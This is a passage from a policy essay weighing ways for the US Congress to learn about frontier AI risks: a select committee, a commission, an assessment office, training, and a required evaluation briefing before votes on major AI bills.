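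The idea became part of a leadership contest after the November elections. Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, withheld his endorsement and urged both candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Van Hollen, to create a select committee. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen replied by promising a joint committee and legislation to require independent evaluations of leading AI companies. Van Hollen lost the leadership contest on December 1.

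Schumer hasn't said whether he supports a joint committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, to protect their own jurisdictions, some incoming House committee chairs have been lobbying against a select panel, and that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has only declined to rule one out.

Opposition to a new committee comes from both parties. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Ted Cruz told a reporter that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", while the Democrat Ron Wyden wanted to see the details first. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, already published her own framework in October, which includes continuous testing and independent audits. With Democrats in the majority,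 she could chair that committee and would have little reason to hand AI to a new one.

Still, the case for a committee is fairly strong. Intelligence Committee members were more likely than other senators to say they had read the Iraq NIE. Some probably sought a seat because they were already interested in the subject, but the committee also gave them staff, access and a reason to read. A member who had studied AI on a select committee could advise colleagues, as Fong's new committee members did.

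The committee's effect would depend largely on whether it could write bills. Saxena reports that the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill, so the sponsors split it up. A ninth committee that could only hold hearings might understand AI better than the other eight but have less influence over the law. A committee that could write bills would have more influence, but the existing chairs would oppose it more strongly. Luján's promise that his committee would "complement, not displace" the others suggests that he would accept the weaker version.

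Past efforts also give some reason for doubt. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a syndicated report, notes that earlier working groups and committees on AI never got bills beyond basic proposals and road maps. A new committee would be more useful with a definite job. For example, a statute could entitle it to the verifiers' unredacted assessments and require it to answer the main findings in writing. The duty would then fall on perhaps 20 members who had agreed to specialise, rather than on all 535 members of Congress.

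The new House caucus has taken on part of this role. Lau and colleagues report that when an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence to find the cause and inform Congress. That may be faster than waiting for a yearly summary. But a caucus can't issue subpoenas, so a company could decline to help, and members might hear mainly from companies willing to talk.

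### A commission, an office and training

Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, have proposed a commission on AI and work that would include ten members of Congress and outside experts. It would publish a first report seven months after the bill became law and its recommendations after 13 months, according to FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking*. Legislators who help write a report are much more likely to know its contents, and they have a reason to defend it to colleagues.

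The commission would study jobs and training, but Congress could use the same design to study the dangers of frontier models. Thirteen months would be too long for a question about a particular model, but short enough for one such as who should license verifiers. Busy members might also leave most of the work to staff and put their names on a report without having engaged much.

A revived technology assessment office would give Congress its own experts. In 2019, Takano, a California Democrat, and Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced bills to bring the office back, but Congress didn't pass them. In her criticism of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, Khan argues that policymakers need to be able to develop policy themselves, and that they are not governing democratically if they merely ratify what companies put forward.

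Hiring would be a problem. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most of the people who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. But an office for Congress could be small. A dozen people who could read a system card critically, phone the evaluators and explain the results would be a big improvement for most members. Members wouldn't have to use the office, so it would mainly help those who already wanted to know.

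Training could reach legislators who haven't learned about AI's dangers on their own. Senator Adam Schiff writes in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that it is "incumbent on all of us to learn and understand the dangers". He has talked to experts and companies for four years and isn't sure that everyone in Congress has done the same.

A one-hour course for every member would take 535 hours in total, compared with 3,745 hours for every member to read one 210-page system card. The course would be most useful if it taught lasting skills, such as asking how often evaluators ran a test, who paid for it and what they couldn't measure, because a course on the latest models would soon be out of date.

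Compulsory training may teach legislators less than expected. They can click through an online course while doing something else, so completing it would not show that they had learned anything. Those who resent the requirement might also learn less than they would have from a colleague they trust.

### A briefing before the vote

A stricter rule would stop a chamber from voting on a major AI bill until members had been offered a briefing on the relevant evaluations. Schumer's request in September was similar, but it wasn't tied to a vote and wouldn't have required any senator to attend.

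Chambers can't easily bind their own members, who answer to voters rather than an employer, though the House already requires its members to take training on workplace rights. A rule requiring a briefing before a vote would be easier to enforce than a rule about what each member must do, because nobody can check whether 435 people paid attention. The presiding officer can check whether the briefing took place, and any member can object if it didn't. The majority could still waive the rule, and a court would probably not step in, as with older rules of this kind, but the waiver could require a recorded vote.

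The chamber could also publish a list of who attended each briefing. Opponents could then use a member's absence in a campaign, which might be a stronger incentive to attend than any formal penalty. But members might sign in, stay for five minutes and leave. The list would be fairer if it included aides, because a member may benefit more from sending an aide for the whole session than from attending briefly.

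Who gives the briefing matters at least as much as who attends. Hatheway objects to any safety system that depends on which company executives are in charge and whom "they wish to brief". A compulsory session with executives could be worse than a voluntary one, because it would guarantee them an audience. Khan points out that under OpenAI's proposal, a developer would write its own safety framework, report on its own model and decide what to redact. She suggests that developers file an unredacted version with a regulator, who could check whether the public one is complete.

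The FRONTIER Act would prohibit developers from knowingly giving a false impression in their reports on new models, which could cover a summary that is accurate line by line but misleading as a whole. Developers could still defend a statement made reasonably and in good faith. Verifiers would also have to disclose any limits on their access, so a legislator could learn early in a briefing what the verifier could not examine. But these rules apply to written reports, so they would not directly cover what a company executive tells legislators in a private session.

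Verifiers would probably be better presenters than developers, provided they know the model well. Anthropic's draft may do more than the FRONTIER Act to ensure that they do. Bullock, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi), thinks the draft has better provisions on auditors' access to information and makes clear that their work would be ongoing. He also thinks it gives the government much weaker powers to make rules and shut models down.

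Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators who found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours, but only to the Commerce Department. Only that department could ask a federal judge to halt the model, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would also override certain state laws. If the department did nothing, it would matter a great deal whether anyone in Congress had also received the warning.

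Secrecy rules would limit who could read some findings. Hawley's bill provides for classified testing. The FRONTIER Act would restrict reports on incidents and internal risks to officials with a specific need to see them, and exempt the verifiers' assessments from public-records requests. That exemption wouldn't stop a committee from demanding an assessment, because the public-records law doesn't allow agencies to withhold information from Congress. A member without a committee's backing would have a harder time getting one.

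A briefing could therefore have a public part that covers what the evaluators tested, how sure they are and what they disagree about, and a closed part that covers only details that could help an attacker. Outside experts could then challenge most of the claims, and members could quote those claims in debate. Whoever ran the briefing would still be tempted to put embarrassing findings in the closed part, so someone independent of both the company and the administration should decide what has to be secret.

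The last objection is that a required briefing would delay legislation, which could be serious if a model was already doing harm. A one-hour briefing wouldn't add much to the time most bills take. The FRONTIER Act had not had its first hearing eight weeks after its introduction, and most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law. The greater danger is that opponents would prevent the briefing in order to block the vote.

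A deadline after which the vote could go ahead anyway would help. OpenAI proposed a similar rule for its own industry, under which government evaluators would test models before release, but a developer could release a model if the evaluators didn't finish in time. Khan objects that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up, and the same would be true in Congress. If the deadline were two weeks and the evaluators needed three, leaders who preferred an uninformed vote could get one by waiting. In an emergency, the chamber could vote first and hold the briefing within a few days, while members could still amend the law to fix any mistakes.

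Such a rule could come from legislation or from the House's own rules. In late 2026, members of both parties were trying to attach limits on chip exports to the annual defence authorisation bill, and a duty to brief Congress on AI evaluations could go into a bill like that. The House could instead include the duty in the rules it adopts at the start of each Congress, next in January 2027. That would take only one simple-majority vote, but the House would have to adopt it again two years later.
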